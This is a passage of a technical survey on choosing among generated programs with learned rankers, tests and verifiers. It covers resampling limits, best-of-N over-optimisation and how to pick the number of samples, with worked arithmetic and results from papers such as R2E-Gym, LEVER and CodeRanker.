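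Comparing alternatives at every step hurt performance. On 202 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 68.5% without a verifier. A simple version of the verifier that outputs only a score raised this to 72.3% when used at 0.5% of the steps, but lowered it to 67.2% when used at every step. Zou and colleagues suspect a mismatch between training and use. In training, the alternatives came from different models and differed clearly, whereas in use they all come from one agent and may differ only slightly.

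MiniMax-M2.7's gain on the full set of 500 is about nine tasks. Zou and colleagues used the 202 tasks to choose the score threshold below which the agent proposes alternatives, so those tasks were not held out. They did not tune the threshold for a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its gain was almost as large, at 1.7 points.

### Calls, context and order

The methods differ widely in how many calls they need:

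| Method | Calls for N candidates | 16 candidates | 128 candidates | Times each program is read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated scores | N | 16 | 128 | 1 |
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 8,128 | N − 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 15 | 127 | about 2 |
| V1-Infer, largest budget | 3N | 48 | 384 | 6 |
| Random groups of 4, three rounds | 3N/4 | 12 | 96 | 3 |
| One list | 1 | 1 | 1, if it fits | 1 |

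A knockout tournament needs the fewest comparisons of the pairwise methods. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs one over eight candidates and compares each pair on several aspects, so a mistake on one aspect doesn't necessarily decide the match. But one wrongly decided match can eliminate the correct program. If only one of the eight programs is correct and the judge is right 80% of the time, that program survives all three rounds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

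The context limit restricts how many candidates a ranker can compare in one list. Sixteen contest programs of 500 tokens each take up 8,000 tokens, but an agent's attempt often runs to 50,000, and only five of those fit into a 256,000-token input. To fit more candidates, researchers shorten each one. Singh and colleagues compared patches without the record of how the agent arrived at them, and Buvanesh and colleagues compared summaries when they tested agents. Quality can also fall long before the context is full, as on LiveCodeBench, where groups of eight produced more systematic errors than smaller groups.

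Language models also sometimes favour a program because of its place in the prompt. Buvanesh and colleagues suspect that this is one of the errors that extra calls can't remove. Shuffling the order for every call should turn a simple preference for the first program into noise that averages out, and judging each pair in both orders cancels the preference but doubles the number of calls. The pseudocode for V1-Infer does neither. In the Swiss phase it lists the higher-scoring program first, so if the prompt keeps that order, a judge that prefers the first program would favour the one that is already ahead.

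Isolated scoring is often enough when a trained ranker produces fine-grained scores, because ties, which comparison would break, are rare. It also suits very large pools. With an untrained judge, repeated isolated ratings are worth trying first because they did well on LiveCodeBench. Landesberg found that, under a strict token budget, comparing all pairs of four answers did worse than isolated scoring with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. Comparison is easier to justify when the pool is small, the judge is strong and its ratings bunch at the top. Even then, picking the best program from a list doesn't show whether they are all wrong, so a system that may decline to answer still needs a score for the winner.

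## Adding test runs to the ranker's judgement

A system that can run code usually discards the candidates that fail the available tests, then uses the ranker to choose among the rest. This order makes sense because a failed test proves a program wrong if the test is correct, while a low ranker score is only a guess.

### What the filter leaves behind

If 10% of 200 candidates are correct and 5% of wrong programs pass the tests, the 20 correct programs pass along with 9 of the 180 wrong ones, so 69% of the programs that pass are correct. If only 1% of the candidates are correct, 2 correct programs and about 10 wrong ones pass, and the share of correct programs falls to 17%. Sampling 2,000 programs instead of 200 yields ten times as many passing programs, both correct and wrong, so the percentages stay the same.

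The rule is simplest in odds. If ε is the fraction of wrong programs that pass,

odds that a survivor is correct = odds that a candidate is correct / ε

For the first pool the odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and for the second from 1:99 to 20:99. A second test suite raises the odds again, dividing them by the fraction of the remaining wrong programs that pass it. If it covers the same kinds of input as the first suite, that fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

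A ranker's score can further raise the odds that a survivor is correct. Suppose a certain score is ten times as common among correct survivors as among wrong ones. A survivor with that score in the second pool then has odds of about 2:1, or 67% instead of 17%. The ratio has to hold among survivors, where it may be much smaller than in the whole pool. CodeRanker was better at spotting crashes than wrong answers, and even a weak test exposes most crashes. A ranker's gain without tests therefore can't be added to the gain from the tests.

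Faulty tests cause a different problem, because they reject correct programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checks of a benchmark for coding agents. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 let incorrect work through. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. If a filter keeps only programs that pass every test, one test with a wrong expected output can remove every correct program in the pool. Counting passed tests is safer, because the same faulty test then lowers each correct program's score by only one point.

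### The limit on resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, applied this arithmetic to systems that keep sampling until a program passes. On any one problem, the chance that the returned program is correct equals the share of passing programs that are correct, however large the budget. A weak generator therefore can't catch up with a strong one if

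P(strong generator is correct in one attempt) > P(weak generator is correct, given that its program passes)

They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They filtered programs with the benchmarks' original tests and used the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which programs were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task and generator on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The weaker a generator was, the more often its passing programs failed the larger suite, and several generators could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

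The generators in this experiment are now outdated, but the arithmetic still holds. Stroebl and colleagues also describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval using a simple mathematical model with two kinds of task and tests that catch 75% of wrong programs. The last row and column below follow from their figures.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 42% | 100% |
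| Correct in one attempt | 87% | 13% | 56% |
| Correct among programs that pass | 96% | 37% | 72% |

Resampling can raise accuracy from 56% to 72%, but no further. Easy tasks finish within one or two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the best policy under these figures is to give up after two attempts.

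This limit applies to systems that return any program that passes. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish such accept-or-reject checks from ranking, which compares the candidates with one another. Every hard task in the table eventually yields a correct program, so a perfect ranker choosing among passing programs could recover the missing 28 points. Stroebl and colleagues doubt that real rankers come close, citing Brown and colleagues' finding that reward models stop improving as the number of samples grows.

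False negatives worry them less, because a system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct program. They note that a verifier might reject every correct solution but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. The audit in *From Dead Code* suggests that it does, since one group of defects consisted of thresholds that a solution following the specification might be unable to meet.

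*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, derives the same formula for the share of passing solutions that are wrong and shows that this share falls as the solve rate rises, even when ε stays fixed. With ε at 5%, the share is 31% for a generator that is right 10% of the time and 5% for one that is right half the time. The pattern can therefore arise without the cause Stroebl and colleagues suspect, which is that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass the tests.

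*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger generators produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often. This probably refers to ε, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can fall while ε rises, so the two results need not conflict. Suppose a strong generator is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Its ε is four times that of the weak generator above, yet only 5% of its passing programs are wrong. The higher ε matters for a ranker when a problem is hard even for the strong generator, because many wrong programs then pass and they are convincing.

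### What a ranker could notice among the survivors

Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives. They found failures on empty lists and large inputs. They also found a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers. The original tests missed this because they contained only integers. A ranker that reads code could in principle catch all of these errors.

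They also found that false positives, programs that passed only the original tests, followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. The instructions asked for a naming convention, short lines or a comment on each line, and the difference held for every generator and every measure. A ranker could use poor style as a clue that a program is wrong, but poor style may only be a sign of a hard task, which does not help in choosing among the programs that passed the original tests for that task.

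### Reading what a program prints

A pass-or-fail filter requires knowing the right output. A ranker can judge a program with less information if it reads what the program returned. *LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early ranker of this kind for tasks such as answering questions about tables, where test cases are hard to obtain. The ranker reads the question, the program and the result of running it, then predicts whether the program is correct.

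A program's result can be enough to show that the program is wrong. If the question asks how many films a director made before 1990, a program that returns a title or a negative number must be wrong, and a ranker can learn to recognise this without knowing the right count. Ni and colleagues mention data types and value ranges as features that hand-written rules handle poorly.

LEVER then adds up the evidence for each distinct result:

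score of a result = Σ over programs with that result of (generator's probability of the program × ranker's probability that it is correct)

Suppose two programs return 12. The generator gave them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and the ranker gives each a 60% chance of being correct. A third program returns 15, with a generator probability of 0.25 and a 70% chance of being correct according to the ranker. The score for 12 is (0.20 × 0.60) + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.18, and the score for 15 is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The system therefore returns a program that prints 12, even though the third program has the highest individual score. The formula combines the ranker's judgement with the generator's confidence and the agreement between programs' outputs. With a Codex model as the generator, LEVER improved accuracy by 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points on four datasets covering table questions, mathematics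 and basic Python.

### Two weak judges with different weaknesses

*R2E-Gym* evaluated tests and a learned ranker, the YES-or-NO model described earlier, on repairs to real software, first separately and then together. Its 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

Each project already had regression tests, which check that a patch doesn't break anything that used to work. A second agent, trained to write tests, explored the project and produced scripts of ten new tests meant to reproduce the reported bug. A patch scored one point for each new test it passed, but only if no other patch did better on the regression tests. Otherwise it scored zero.

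| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned ranker | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Learned ranker and regression tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Learned ranker and all tests | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% | 100% |

The learned ranker alone gains 8.4 points and the tests alone gain 9.3. Together they gain 16.6, almost the sum of the two, so their mistakes must differ a good deal. Over half of what the tests add to the ranker comes from regression tests, which the project's developers had already written.

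Most of the new tests did not distinguish good patches from bad ones, either because they already passed on the buggy code or because they failed even on the correct fix. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. A few tests, which the paper calls toxic, passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. For a small group of tasks, toxic tests made up as much as 10% of the total.

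The learned ranker gives fine-grained scores that rarely tie, but it may rely too heavily on the agent's claims. On one incorrect attempt that it accepted, its attention was strongest on passages where the agent said the fix worked. With a version of the ranker that received only the final patch, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The paper interprets this drop as a sign that the ranker depends on the agent's commentary, but this version also lost the output of the agent's commands, which is genuine evidence.

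The combined score for a patch is

combined score = number of new tests passed + learned score, for the n patches with the highest learned scores

and every other patch is out. The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so among the remaining patches it only breaks ties. Here is an example with n = 3:

| Patch | Learned score | Tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 7 | 7.92 |
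| B | 0.81 | 8 | 8.81 |
| C | 0.64 | 8 | 8.64 |
| D | 0.15 | 9 | out |

The system returns B. D passed the most tests, but the ranker gave it a low score, and a toxic test could easily explain its extra point. The usual order is reversed here: the ranker filters the patches first, and the tests then choose among those left. Keeping only the ranker's top n patches raised the result by 1.2 points, from 49.8% to 51.0%. That is a difference of six tasks, which could be chance.

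Better tests helped more, as the combination solved only 48.8% of tasks with tests from an existing system that wrote them without exploring the project. Extra tests could also be a better use of computing time than extra attempts. Adding five attempts to an initial 16 per task raised the solve rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead, which usually take much less computing time, raised it to 49.3%.

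### When the test writer shares the generator's mistake

Combining two sources of evidence works only if they don't fail together. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what happens when a model writes the tests. *Verification Trap* examines a bad case where the same false statement misleads both the generator and the test writer.

The researchers added one sentence to each task description. It stated that the input was already sorted for HumanEval+ and MBPP, and that inputs would never be larger than 100 for LiveCodeBench. The hidden tests stayed the same, so a program that relied on the added sentence could fail them. A control version added a true but irrelevant sentence instead. For each version, a model wrote 64 programs, a test writer that saw the same description produced tests, and the system returned the program that passed the largest share of those tests.

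These are the results on HumanEval+ for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model:

| | Original description | With the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| First program correct | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Chosen program correct | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| Pool contains a correct program | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Correct program present but passed over | 4.7% | 12.0% |

The accuracy of the chosen program fell by 13.8 points: 6.5 because fewer pools contained a correct program, and 7.3 because the selector more often chose an incorrect program when a correct one was available. The share of the gap closed dropped from 31% to 18%. This was the largest fall among the eleven combinations of model and benchmark, and the average was 8.4 points. The selector missed available correct programs more often in all eleven, though the increase was statistically significant on its own in only four.

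In one example, the chosen program assumed that once it had found an even number in a list, all later numbers would be even too. The generated tests never mixed the order of odd and even numbers, so the program passed, and the system chose it over a program in the same pool that checked every number. Across HumanEval+, 41% of the 32-billion-parameter model's list tests used an unsorted list. That share fell to 22% with the false statement and was 42% with the irrelevant sentence.

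A further experiment measured how much the test writer contributed to the failures. The researchers kept a set of programs written under the false statement and removed the statement only from the test writer's prompt. With the 32-billion-parameter model writing the tests, correct programs were passed over 7.9 points less often. Leaving the statement in that prompt and increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 helped much less. It made no difference on HumanEval+ and reduced the failures by 2.6 points on MBPP.

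The researchers then looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the misleading tests. They used the smaller 7-billion-parameter model and only the HumanEval+ tasks where the pattern of test results suggested a high risk of a bad choice.

| What was added | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% |
| More candidates | 76.7% |
| More tests from the misled writer | 78.0% |
| Preference for rewritten programs when test scores are close | 81.1% |
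| A reviewer that reads the code | 81.8% |
| The same reviewer, from several angles | 82.4% |

The reviewer is a language model with no special training. It reads the task and one program, then rates how much the program relies on assumptions that the task doesn't justify. The system combines this rating with the test score, so the method is another hybrid of test runs and a judge that only reads. This combination brings accuracy back to about the 82.1% that the same model reached with the original descriptions.

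That recovery is probably optimistic. The pools in the last three rows also contained programs that a model had rewritten from a description with the false statement removed and a warning against assuming sorted input added. Someone with a misleading task description wouldn't have that corrected copy. Preferring the rewritten programs without using a reviewer did almost as well, and the last three rows differ from one another by about one task each. More encouragingly, the reviewer still reached 80.4% when it was given the false statement.

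Most of these selectors rely on generated tests, and none is a trained ranker, so the result applies to learned rankers only by analogy. A ranker reads the same task description as the generator, so a false sentence in it could mislead both. Adding language-model judges may not prevent this, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that it can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

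### Choosing which check to run

Checks can be laborious, especially when a person has to work out the right output. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which partial check to run next. The method starts from claims on which the candidates disagree. For programs, a claim might be that the right output for a certain input is 7. A check that confirms this claim supports every program that prints 7 and counts against all the others, so it informs many comparisons at once.

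In their method, a check with reliability κ adds log(κ / (1 − κ)) to the log-odds of the candidates it supports and subtracts the same amount from those it contradicts. Suppose program A has a score of 0.6, program B has 0.5, and a check supports B and contradicts A. If κ is 0.8, the check multiplies B's odds by 4 and divides A's by 4. B rises to 0.80 and A drops to 0.27, so the choice changes from A to B. If κ is 0.55, both end up at about 0.55, with A still slightly ahead, so the choice doesn't change.

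The method estimates how much each possible check would raise the best candidate's score, divides this by the resources the check uses, and runs the check with the highest ratio. A test that all the leading programs pass has no value by this measure, however accurate it is, and most of the generated tests in *R2E-Gym* have this problem. In the ideal case, where 16 candidates represent every combination of four yes-or-no claims, four checks identify the right one, while checking whole candidates one by one can take 15.

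Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions about medical images, so its value for code is unknown. It beat majority voting by only 0.26 to 0.58 points on four datasets, and on two of them the difference could have been due to chance. The checks on single claims mostly had reliabilities near 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Unit tests with known answers are far more reliable, so the method might work better on programs.

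### Learned checks that are programs themselves

Most learned rankers are neural networks whose reasons nobody can inspect. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead learns a small set of short Python functions, each of which accepts or rejects an output for one reason. A language model writes several starting sets from labelled examples, and a search improves them over 20 rounds. In each round, the model uses examples that the current set wrongly accepted or rejected to propose up to three revised sets. The search favours accurate sets with few functions, and the final sets contain one to six.

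On 182 LiveCodeBench problems with programs by GPT-4.1, the best search raised the F1 score from 47.4 to 79.6. (F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that are accepted.) Pezeshkpour and Hruschka calculated this score on the same labelled programs that had guided the search, and they reported the best of several settings. They also applied the checks, unchanged, to programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and got 78.7. This is good evidence that the checks work for a second generator, but it doesn't show that they work on new problems, because the problems were the same.

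The learned checks are easy to read, and some look sounder than others. The best set for LiveCodeBench checks that the code parses, that it has the required class or function, and that it passes the sample tests if those results are available. It also checks for comments with words such as "probably" or "maybe". Such comments may well be more common in wrong programs from these two generators, but deleting a comment doesn't fix a program. A language model extracts some of the facts that the checks use, so they aren't fully mechanical.

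When GPT-4.1 could call the checks on its own drafts, its accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 39.0% to 42.9%, which is about seven more problems solved. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested also using the checks for reranking but did not test this. A set of accept-or-reject checks would leave many candidates tied, so it would probably have to work as a filter, with a ranker choosing among the programs it accepts.

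## How many programs to sample

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct program, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the ranker scores above every correct one. Expected coverage never falls as the pool grows, while ranked pass@1 can rise, level off or fall.

### A model with overrated programs

Suppose each program sampled for a problem is correct with probability c. With probability t, it is overrated, meaning it is wrong but scores above every correct program. Otherwise, it is wrong and scores below every correct program.

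The ranker then chooses correctly from a pool of N samples when the pool contains at least one correct program and no overrated one. The chance of no overrated program is (1 − t)^N. This includes pools that have no correct program either, which occur with probability (1 − t − c)^N. Subtracting them gives

chance that the chosen program is correct = (1 − t)^N − (1 − t − c)^N

These are the results for c = 0.10 and t = 0.01:

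| Samples | Pool has a correct program | Pool has an overrated program | Chosen program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 21% | 72.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |

Only one program in a hundred is overrated, yet with 100 samples the ranker returns a wrong program 63% of the time. Going from N samples to N + 1 changes the chance of a correct choice by

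c (1 − t − c)^N − t × (chance of a correct choice with N samples)

The first term is the chance that the new program is correct and the pool had no correct or overrated program before it. The second is the chance that the new program is overrated and replaces a correct choice. The first term shrinks quickly as the pool grows, so any t above zero eventually produces a decline.

The height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio of c to t. The peak is about 95% with a hundred correct programs for each overrated one, about 72% with ten, and about 25% with one. The best N also depends on how hard the problem is. If t is 0.01 and the generator solves a problem half the time, accuracy peaks at 93% with six samples. If the generator solves it 1% of the time, the peak comes at 69 samples.

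In the budget example described earlier, Emadi held selection accuracy constant as the pool grew, but notes that it can rise or fall in practice. Here, selection accuracy falls from 100% with one sample to 80% with 23 and 37% with 100.

The model assumes that samples are independent, that c and t are fixed for each problem, and that scores fall into three separate bands. Separate draws from one generator at the same settings meet the first two assumptions, but real scores overlap. Some correct programs outscore some overrated ones, and a larger pool also adds correct programs with higher scores. The decline can therefore be slower than in the table, or absent.

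A benchmark's curve also averages over problems with different values of c and t, so it can be nearly flat while accuracy on individual problems changes greatly in opposite directions. For example, if a benchmark consists of the problem in the table and a harder one with c = 0.01 and no overrated programs, its average accuracy is (1 − 0.89^N) / 2, which levels off near 50%. But between 23 and 100 samples, accuracy on the first problem drops from 72.5% to 37%, while accuracy on the second rises from 21% to 63%.

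### Curves from real rankers

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier for school mathematics chose better as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, and worse beyond that. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They used 100 solutions in most experiments because that gave most of the benefit for much less computation. Those models are obsolete, and mathematics solutions are not programs, so 400 is not a guide for a current code ranker.

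For coding agents, whether more attempts help seems to depend on how much data the ranker was trained on. Shum and colleagues sometimes saw results worsen as the pool grew when they used fewer than 5,000 training attempts, but generally saw them improve with more than 20,000. They tested pools of up to 32 attempts per task and averaged five random draws for each smaller pool size, so a single unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the trend. They attribute the decline to attempts unlike anything in the training data, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. In the model, more training data lowers t. Even with a well-trained ranker, results could still start to decline beyond 32 attempts.

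The training loss may matter too. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of programs per problem up to 200 and found that Top Pass, which uses a ranking loss, beat CodeRanker at every pool size, with a lead that was still growing at 200. They attribute this to wrong programs taking up more of the top places in CodeRanker's list as the pool grows. This fits the model, but the lead on CodeContests is only a few problems even at 200, so its growth on that benchmark is weak evidence.

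*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three rankers on the same agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 55.0% of the tasks with one attempt. When the paper's own 32-billion-parameter ranker chose among several attempts, the share rose steadily, reaching 68.2% at eight attempts. With a ranker from *R2E-Gym*, the share levelled off at around five attempts and reached 59.4% at eight. With an OpenHands ranker, it fluctuated beyond three attempts and reached 59.6%.

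They credit the difference to their ranker predicting a detailed test report before giving a verdict. But their ranker receives the reference patch and the hidden tests, which a deployed ranker would not have, while the other two receive only the record of the attempt. The comparison therefore can't show that predicting a test report makes larger pools safer. Even with the reference patch, their ranker agreed with the real test results on only 75% of attempts in a separate evaluation. The contrast between levelling off and fluctuating is also slight, since the two weaker rankers finished one task apart and one percentage point is only five tasks.

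### Why the highest scores can mislead

Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when stronger selection by an imperfect score makes the true result worse. The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

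Their analysis leads to a formula that covers any pattern of ranker errors. Let u be a program's score percentile among all the programs the generator might write for a problem, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the share of programs at that percentile that are correct. All N samples fall below percentile u with probability u^N, so the top-scoring one has the density N u^(N−1), and

accuracy with N samples = ∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

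The overrated-program model is the special case where r(u) is 0 in the top 1% of scores, 1 in the next 10% and 0 below that. In general, the chosen program's average percentile is N / (N + 1). With 100 samples, that is about the 99th percentile, so accuracy depends mostly on whether programs with extremely high scores are correct. An AUC or calibration error calculated over all candidates gives little information about those programs.

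Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that is too general as stated. They claim that, as N grows, the true result either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, which would make the best N easy to find. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of programs are wrong, the next 40% are correct, the next 9.9% are wrong and the top 0.1% are correct. The formula then gives an accuracy of 61% with 3 samples, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-N when correctness first rises and then falls with the score. A real ranker may well behave that way, but measuring the full range of N that the compute budget allows is safer than stopping at the first dip.

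Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how choosing the best of N samples can turn a small average error in the ranker's scores into a large one. Let ε² be the mean squared error of those scores on programs sampled from the generator. Choosing the best of N returns any given program at most N times as often as the generator writes it, so a rare scoring error can become up to N times as common among the chosen programs. The average error on the chosen program is therefore at most √(N ε²), a bound that grows with N.

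When an answer is simply right or wrong, their result limits the shortfall from perfect accuracy to roughly

e^(−cN) + √(N ε²)

The first term reflects the chance that the pool contains no correct program, and the second reflects over-optimisation. Balancing them gives a best N of about (1/c) × ln(1/ε). If the overrated programs are the only large errors in the example, ε² is about 0.01 and ε about 0.1, and the formula gives 10 × 2.3, or 23. This matches the exact peak partly by luck, because the theory leaves out constant factors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows with √N, so better analysis can't remove the second term in general.

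### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling at a chosen N. The others change how the system chooses from a large pool, or make programs that the ranker overrates rarer.

Take a pool of 100 with the average make-up from the example: one overrated program with a score of 1.0, ten correct ones with 0.9 and 89 wrong ones with 0.2. Choosing the highest score always returns the overrated program. Two other rules do much better:

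| Rule | Chance of returning a correct program |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 0% |
| Random choice from the whole pool | 10% |
| Random choice weighted by e^(8 × score) | 80% |
| Pessimistic choice with a cutoff of 0.6 | 88% |

The weighted random choice is soft best-of-n. The number 8 sets how strongly it favours high scores. Replacing 8 with zero would make every program equally likely, and replacing it with a very large number would mean always taking the highest score. The overrated program is still more likely to be chosen than any other single program, but the ten correct ones together have a higher chance. The rule lowers accuracy when no program is overrated. In a pool with ten correct programs and no overrated one, it returns a correct program 97% of the time, while taking the highest score would always return a correct one.

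The pessimistic rule, from Huang and colleagues, discards every candidate below a cutoff and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Here the overrated program has a weight of 0.4 and the ten correct ones have 0.3 each, so the chance of a correct choice is 3.0 / 3.4. Adding samples in the same proportions leaves this chance unchanged, so the method does not get worse as N grows. The method still needs a good cutoff, because at 0.95 only the overrated program would remain.

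Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With a weak reward model and 8,192 answers per question, choosing the highest-scoring answer lowered accuracy on the school mathematics set GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single answer from the generator, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, both methods gained 12% to 13%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the comparison used the pessimistic rule's best setting and an untuned N. Huang and colleagues suspect that a well-chosen N is already nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong. Programs graded by tests also either pass or fail, so pessimism may add little when N is well chosen.

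Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on summaries and on answers to instructions. In an artificial test, they reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses and left the other scores perfect. With about 50 or more samples, the best soft setting gave around 10% more true reward than taking the highest score. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average and takes the highest score. This method can also over-optimise, so the average still needs tuning.

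Voting among the top-ranked candidates also relies on the idea that correct programs can outnumber an overrated one. In the example pool, the top five are the overrated program and four correct ones. Cobbe and colleagues found it best to let the top three to five solutions vote when they sampled 100 mathematics solutions, and about the top 30 when they sampled 3,200. Voting on programs requires comparing their outputs, so the system must be able to run the programs. LEVER's scoring of shared results, described earlier, is a related method that has worked on basic Python.

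Using several rankers helps to the extent that they overrate different programs. Suppose a system takes the lower of two rankers' scores, and the second ranker overrates half of the programs that the first overrates. Then t falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the peak in the example rises from 72.5% to 82%, provided the correct programs keep their high scores. Rankers trained on labels from the same thin tests may share many more errors. Khalaf and colleagues list such ensembles among remedies that have had varying success. For code, the closest equivalent is *R2E-Gym*, which successfully combines a learned ranker with tests.

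A system can also generate programs one at a time and return the first whose score passes a threshold. If the threshold is just below the scores of the correct programs, the system in the example returns a correct program 10 times out of 11 (91%), after about nine samples on average. This beats the best result from choosing the highest-scoring program, because the system doesn't keep searching for an extreme score. But one threshold has to suit every problem, and a ranker's scores partly reflect how hard the problem is.

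Emadi works out when another attempt is worthwhile under such a stopping rule. Suppose a candidate is correct with probability 0.2, and the checker accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. About 82% of the programs the system returns are then correct, however many attempts it may make. Tests with false positives impose the same kind of limit. If a wrong program does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, each attempt has an expected value of 0.18 − 5 × 0.04 = −0.02, so another attempt would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

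For code, the most direct evidence on growing pools of programs comes from work on better training, using Lyu and colleagues' loss function or Shum and colleagues' larger training sets. The results in mathematics and text make the randomised and pessimistic rules worth trying on programs, but they don't show how much either rule would help.

### Choosing N from a measured curve

The best N depends on the ranker, the generator and the problems, so it has to be measured. The procedure below needs only one large pool of samples per problem.

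1. **Collect the pools.** Take problems that resemble the intended use and that played no part in training the ranker. Draw M candidates for each, with M larger than any N under consideration, then score them all and label them with the best available tests.

2. **Calculate the whole curve from those pools.** Sort each problem's candidates by score. The candidate in position i is the top scorer in a random subset of size N with probability C(M − i, N − 1) / C(M, N), in the notation of the pass@k formula. Adding this up over the correct candidates gives the exact average accuracy for subsets of size N, without drawing any subsets. Average the result over the problems. If scores tie, put the tied candidates in random order and average over several orders.

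3. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Resample the problems with replacement and recalculate the curve many times. If two pool sizes lead to different outcomes on 10% of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points. When the data can't separate two values of N, take the smaller one.

4. **Subtract the cost.** Keep increasing N while the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a correct program, exceeds the cost of generating and scoring the extra candidates.

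To illustrate step 2, suppose a pool has five candidates that are, from highest score to lowest, wrong, correct, correct, wrong and wrong. With N = 2, the second candidate scores highest in three of the ten possible pairs and the third in two, so the chosen program is correct in five of the ten. The full curve for N = 1 to 5 is 40%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The value at N = 5 depends only on the top-scoring candidate, so a real curve is most reliable for N well below M.

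For step 4, suppose a correct program is worth $50 and each additional sample costs $1. An extra sample is then worth taking only if it raises accuracy by at least 2 points. In the model with c = 0.10 and t = 0.01, the twelfth sample adds 2.2 points and the thirteenth adds 1.8, so the best choice is 12 samples, with an accuracy of 64%. Increasing the number to 23, where accuracy peaks, would add 8.6 points, worth $4.30, but cost another $11. If the system must always return a program and wrong programs do harm, the $50 should include the harm that a correct choice avoids.

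For short programs, an extra sample usually takes so little compute that over-optimisation sets the limit on N, while for coding agents the compute needed for another full attempt often sets it first. Plotting separate curves for easy and hard problems also helps, because the best N can differ several-fold between them. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, also needs true labels for a one-time calibration, and they note that an ordinary search over settings can find a good value too. Once N is fixed, the reported accuracy should come from fresh problems, because the peak of a noisy curve tends to overstate accuracy.

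## When the gain does not carry over to new problems

A ranker's gain can shrink on new problems by far more than noise would explain. CodeRanker is a clear early example. In 2022, it raised the share of problems solved with Codex's programs from 26% to 39.6% on the APPS validation set, but only from 3.8% to 4.5% on the test set. A better ranker could have gained much more on the test set, because Codex had solved 24.1% of those problems at least once in 100 tries.

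### One ranker on four problem sets

Inala and colleagues trained CodeRanker on APPS, then applied it to HumanEval and MBPP without further training. The table shows the results for pools of 100 Codex programs. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Problem set | Problems | Random program | Ranker's choice | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS validation | 600 | 26.0% | 39.6% | 100% | 18% |
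| APPS test | 5,000 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 3% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
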